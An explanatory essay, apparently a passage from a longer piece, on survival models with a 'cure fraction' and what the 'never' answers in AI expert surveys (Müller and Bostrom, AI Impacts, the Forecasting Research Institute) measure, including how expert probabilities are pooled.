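Komiyama and colleagues applied the model to Mercari, a Japanese online flea market where most sellers are ordinary people who keep unsold items at home. They want to know whether a T-shirt will sell within a week or a few months, not whether it would eventually sell if they kept it forever.

They analysed 98,258 short-sleeved or sleeveless tops listed in 2020. Their records ran to June 2023, but they ignored every sale after 1 January 2021 to imitate a study with incomplete follow-up. By that date 66,298 items had sold, and they treated the other 31,960 as censored. The survival curve drops sharply after listing and levels off at around 30%.

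The results changed with the deadline. Women's items were more likely than men's to sell within a week, but less likely to sell within three months or, in the usual model, ever. The month of listing made the largest difference. In the usual model, the odds of ever selling were high for January and February listings and fell steadily towards December. With a one-week deadline, the odds were best from May to August, when people in Japan want short sleeves. With a three-month deadline, they rose from January to May and declined from July.

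The new model gives a more believable seasonal pattern but predicts only slightly better. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the new model scored 0.596 for sales within a week and the usual one scored 0.584. For sales within three months, the scores were 0.600 and 0.598. Komiyama and colleagues expected a small difference because both models use the same information about each item and differ mainly in what they estimate.

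A forecaster of a single event can't use this estimation method, because a deadline doesn't give her a sample. She has to supply π_c from her own judgement, as she did her credence in "never".

She can still ask whether AGI will arrive by a deadline instead of whether it will ever arrive. With a deadline of 2100, Nora and Lars both put the probability that AGI misses it at π_c = 29%, and their disagreement about later centuries no longer matters. While AGI has not arrived, each can update this probability by dividing it by the current value of S(t). After ten years without AGI, it rises to 36% for Nora and 38% for Lars. The question will be settled by the end of 2100. Komiyama and colleagues advise choosing a deadline that suits the decision and trying several if the right one is unclear, which is also sensible for a single event.

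### Should a forecaster stop saying "never"?

Forecasters have a good case for giving only dated probabilities. Other people can check them whether or not AGI arrives by the date, and they don't depend on guesses about the year 3000. Most plans that depend on AGI, such as a pension or a training course, will end well before 2100, and Nora and Lars would make nearly the same plans.

The difference between "never" and "very late" can matter for decisions about the distant future, but only if the decision-maker gives distant benefits nearly the same weight as present ones. Suppose a foundation could endow an institute that would be useful in every year without AGI. The expected number of useful years is the area under the survival curve. Up to 2100, Nora expects 39 useful years and Lars expects 37. Over the next thousand years, she expects 227 and he expects 106, so the institute is worth more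 than twice as much to her. But if the foundation discounts future benefits by 2% a year, all the institute's future useful years together are worth 26 present years to Nora and 25 to Lars.

A better reason to keep "never" is that some of the hypotheses behind it imply a hazard of exactly zero, so evidence about them also changes the forecast for near dates. Suppose Nora's 20% for "never" is entirely her credence that AGI is impossible, and she reads an argument that is three times as likely to be available if AGI is impossible as if it is possible. Her credence in "never" rises to 43%, and her probability of no AGI by 2100 rises from 29% to 49%. If she had recorded only the 29%, she couldn't have worked out the new figure, because she wouldn't know how much of the 29% came from impossibility rather than delay.

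Lars could reply that he doesn't need "never", because no reader of his forecast could tell it apart from a yearly hazard of one in a billion. He is right about that, but his current curve gives only a 0.3% chance that the hazard is below one in ten thousand. To respond to the argument as Nora does, he would have to move about 20% of his credence to hazards very close to zero, and his forecast would then match hers for every date that matters to them.

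## What do the "never" figures in expert surveys measure?

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, 3.9% said AGI cannot be achieved, and 22.3% said it already exists.

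The 3.9% represents four people. Like a cure fraction, it is a share of a population, but this population consists of researchers who were all asked about the same event. If they were a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole profession giving this answer would be about 1.5% to 9.6%. Cybernews could narrow the interval by polling 10,000 researchers, but that would only measure more precisely how common the opinion is.

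The share of experts who answer "never" also differs from the experts' average credence in "never". If all 103 researchers had a 10% credence that AGI never arrives, the average would be 10%, but probably none of them would say that AGI cannot be achieved. Neither number is a cure fraction, which for AGI is either 0 or 1.

### Who answers "never"?

In 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark 50 years since the conference that began their field. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never" and 50 chose "more than 50 years", as Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. On the same day, 21% of voters said we will never understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 14%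 said the same of the brain's architecture.

Each voter could pick only one answer. Someone certain of "never" would have picked it, but someone who gave 35% to "never", 33% to "more than 50 years" and 32% to everything earlier might have picked it too. The 41% vote for "never" in the first vote therefore doesn't measure the group's average credence.

Later surveys asked for probabilities. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked participants at a 2011 conference in Oxford by what year they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to machines that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The form invited participants to write "never" if they thought this would not happen. Of the 35 respondents, two implied that it was impossible and three that its eventual probability was between 50% and 90%. If the other 30 all named a year for the 90% level, their credence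 in "never" was at most 10% each. The group's average credence in "never" could then be anywhere from 7% to 19%, although only 6% had ruled the milestone out.

Müller and Bostrom put a similar question to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 people replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. For each of the three probabilities, respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". Two people ticked it at the 10% level, seven at the 50% level and 28 at the 90% level.

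A tick at the 90% level is a fairly mild statement. It means only that the person's probability of HLMI never gets as high as 90%, so her credence in "never" is above 10%. If everyone answered all three parts consistently, the ticks divide the respondents as follows:

| Where the person ticked "never" | People | Credence in "never" |
|---|---|---|
| At all three levels | 2 | Above 90% |
| At 50% and 90% | 5 | Between 50% and 90% |
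| At 90% only | 21 | Between 10% and 50% |
| Nowhere | 142 | At most 10% |

The average credence in "never" could be as low as 4% or as high as 18%. Two writers could report from the same survey that 1% or 16% of experts said "never", depending on which row of boxes they used. A third could report 18%, the share of respondents who ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a question about research approaches. About 30 people ticked that box, and at least 23 of them did not tick "never" at the 50% level.

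Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they did the same for the medians, their date of 2075 for a 90% chance of HLMI is the median of the 142 people who named a year. They could have included the 28 who answered "never" by ranking that answer after every year, which would have moved the median further down the list. Leaving them out is like excluding unsolved conjectures from an estimate of how long conjectures take to solve. AI Impacts' summary of the survey, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, gives the median dates and doesn't mention "never".

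Respondents to both surveys were also told to assume that no catastrophe or major disruption halts science. Someone who was sure that computers could match humans but expected a nuclear war to prevent it should therefore not have answered "never". The answers mostly concern whether the technology is feasible, and feasibility is only part of a credence that AGI never arrives.

People who think the question is confused may not answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, which gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away but were too few to rule it out.

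### Surveys without a box for "never"

AI Impacts has run four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the group changed the definition partly because it feared people had taken the earlier one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

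Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give probabilities for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Neither version has a question about "never", so respondents who give it some probability have to express that in another way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the 2023 survey's answers for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The mean was about 784,000 years, but the median was only 70. A few people must have typed enormous numbers, and some of them may have meant "never".

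In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and average the resulting curves. Every gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so this method sets each respondent's credence in "never" to zero, whatever they believe. The median answers for full automation were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who gives those three answers could have any credence in "never" from 0 to 90%.

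The averaged curve for full automation appears to level off. In Adamczewski's recalculation, it reaches 50% in 2110, 59 years after reaching 20%, and takes another 733 years to reach 80%. He found that the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. By 2500, most of the curves are close to 100%, but a minority with much lower values hold the average down. In patient survival data, a flat stretch like this would suggest that some patients are cured. Here it reflects how many respondents expect automation to take a very long time, if it happens at all.

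Grace and colleagues also draw a 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, and it is narrow because thousands of people took part. Individual opinions differ widely. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

Small changes of wording have large effects on these surveys, and there is no reason to think a question about "never" would be different. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do all tasks by 2047 and of machines that can do all occupations by 2116, although the two mean nearly the same thing. People who gave years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations persisted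 in the latest survey, which 1,580 people answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report in Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Those answers are now nearly two years old, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

### The panel of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does.

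For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

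The remaining 20% covers every way AGI could miss this target, not only the possibility that it never arrives. AGI could arrive in 2120. A government could build it in secret, or a company could sell it at six times the cost of human workers. Most panelists could also refuse to accept that a qualifying system is AGI. A panelist could answer 80% because of these possibilities and still have a credence of only 1% or 2% in "never".

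The dates don't help to divide up the 20%. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the chance that the panel agrees by that year:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The probability that the panel has not yet agreed falls from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100. Someone could expect it to keep halving every 35 years, to 10% by 2135 and 5% by 2170, in which case the whole 20% would represent late arrival. Someone else could give the same answers but think the whole 20% is the chance that the panel never agrees. FRI could distinguish the two by also asking how likely this is to happen later if it doesn't happen before 2100.

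The table also shows that the median year is easy to misread. A headline might say that experts expect AGI by 2050, but on these figures the chance of it by then is only 40%. To find the year with an overall chance of 50%, let F_u(t) = 1 − S_u(t) be the probability of arrival by time t, given that AGI arrives. The overall probability is (1 − π)F_u(t). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives

F_u = 0.5 / (1 − π)

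In FRI's question, π is the probability of missing the 2100 deadline, and F_u is the probability given that the panel agrees in time. With π = 0.2, the formula gives F_u = 0.625, which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the overall median falls in about 2057. If π were one third, F_u would be 0.75 and the median would move to 2065. If π were above one half, the median would not fall before 2100.

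The 2057 figure is only an illustration, because 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers. The expert who gave the median answer in one set may not have given it in the other. Suppose each of a panel's three members thinks that AGI, if it arrives before 2100, is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2026 to her own cutoff year.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Overall median year |
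|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2038 | 2041 |
| B | 50% | 2050 | 2074 |
| C | 90% | 2062 | 2066 |

The group's medians are 80% and 2050, which combine to give an overall median of 2056. The three experts' own overall medians are 2041, 2066 and 2074, so the middle one is ten years later than the combined figure. To get the correct figure for the real panel, FRI would first have to calculate each expert's overall median.

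A median also doesn't show how many experts are sceptical. A panel's median is 80% if every member says 80%, but it is also 80% if 60% of members say 80% and 40% say 0%, even though the average is then only 48%.

In some earlier questions, FRI asked directly about the panel's future opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, quotes one about what percentage of panelists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Suppose one forecaster expects half the panel to choose "rapid", while another expects the panel to be unanimous and gives "rapid" an even chance of being its choice. Both expect a share of 50% on average, but only the second has given a probability that the panel will call progress rapid. The 2026 AGI question avoids this ambiguity because panelists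 give the probability of a definite event, a majority agreeing before 2100.

### Two groups with the same average

Suppose that in one group of ten experts, nine are certain that AGI will arrive and one is certain that it never will. In a second group, all ten have a 10% credence in "never". Everyone who thinks that AGI can arrive uses the same latency distribution. The average probability that AGI has not arrived by time t is

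0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × S_u(t)

in the first group. In the second, each expert's own probability is 0.1 + 0.9 S_u(t), so the average is the same. Anyone who sees only the averaged curve can't tell a divided group from one whose members all have the same moderate doubt.

Of ten patients with a cure fraction of 10%, one would be cured and nine would eventually relapse. The ten experts, however, are all describing the same future. In the divided group, either the sceptic is right or the other nine are. Adding people to either camp doesn't change this, just as adding laboratories can't produce a plateau if they all face the same obstacle.

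The two groups behave differently if years pass without AGI. Suppose S_u halves every ten years, as it did for the forecaster in the earlier examples. By the updating formula, each expert in the second group reaches a 31% credence in "never" after 20 years and 64% after 40. Nobody's credence changes in the first group, because the formula leaves a credence of 0% or 100% unchanged.

A reader who starts by trusting the ten experts in the first group equally can still reweight them as years pass without AGI, as Davidson reweights his rival models. After 20 years, the sceptic's weight has risen from 10% to 31%, the same figure that each expert in the second group reaches.

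| | Nine certain of arrival, one certain of "never" | Ten with a 10% credence in "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who think "never" is more likely than not, at the start | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The same headcount after 40 years without AGI | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average credence in "never" at the start | 10% | 10% |
| New average after 20 years | 10% | 31% |
| Reader's credence after 20 years, using new weights | 31% | 31% |

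So averaging the experts' updated opinions can give a different result from updating their average opinion. A reader who repeated the survey of the first group would find the same 10% each time and might conclude that she had learned nothing over the years. In the second group, a headcount would stay at zero for about 32 years and then jump to ten.

Real headcounts also change because different people take part. AI Impacts invites authors who have recently published at leading conferences. If thousands of enthusiasts join the field and a few sceptics retire, the share who say "never" will fall even if nobody changes their mind. FRI can avoid this problem by surveying the same people again. Its report compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in 2025 and again in 2026 about AI's impact by 2040.

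### Can one expert veto "never"?

Averaging probabilities makes sense for a reader who thinks one of the experts has the right model but doesn't know which. The average also depends little on how extreme an opinion is. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair.

Another method is to convert each probability to odds and take their geometric mean, which for n experts is the nth root of the product of their odds. This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. If all the experts have the same latency distribution, this method also gives the same result whether a reader pools first or updates first, because 20 years without AGI multiplies each expert's odds on "never" by four, and so multiplies the geometric mean by four.

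This method fails when any expert answers exactly 0% or 100%. If nine experts give "never" 10% and the tenth gives it 0%, the product of the odds is zero, and so is the pooled credence, so one answer overrides the other nine. If the tenth had said 100% instead, the pooled credence would be 100%. In the group of nine believers and one sceptic, the zeros and the 100% conflict, and the result is undefined. Adamczewski could not use the method on the AI Impacts data because many respondents had typed 0% or 100%.

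He tried replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones before pooling. This removes the veto, but the result then depends on the limit that the analyst chooses. For nine experts at 10% and one at 0%, the pooled credence in "never" would be:

| What the analyst puts in place of 0% | Pooled credence in "never" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% |
| One in a million | 3.4% |
| One in a billion | 1.7% |

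The simple average is 9%. Adamczewski considers the choice of limit too subjective for a headline result and uses the median instead, though he says his confidence in that choice is very low. The median of these ten answers is 10%, so the lone believer has no effect on it. In the group of nine believers and one sceptic, the median credence in "never" is 0%, so the sceptic has no effect either.

How to treat the 0% depends on what the expert meant by it. He may have written 0% for anything below half a percent, and a rounded answer shouldn't override those of nine colleagues. If he is certain that AGI will arrive, a reader should ask for his reasons, because his answer should override the others only if he has a proof, not just a strong hunch.
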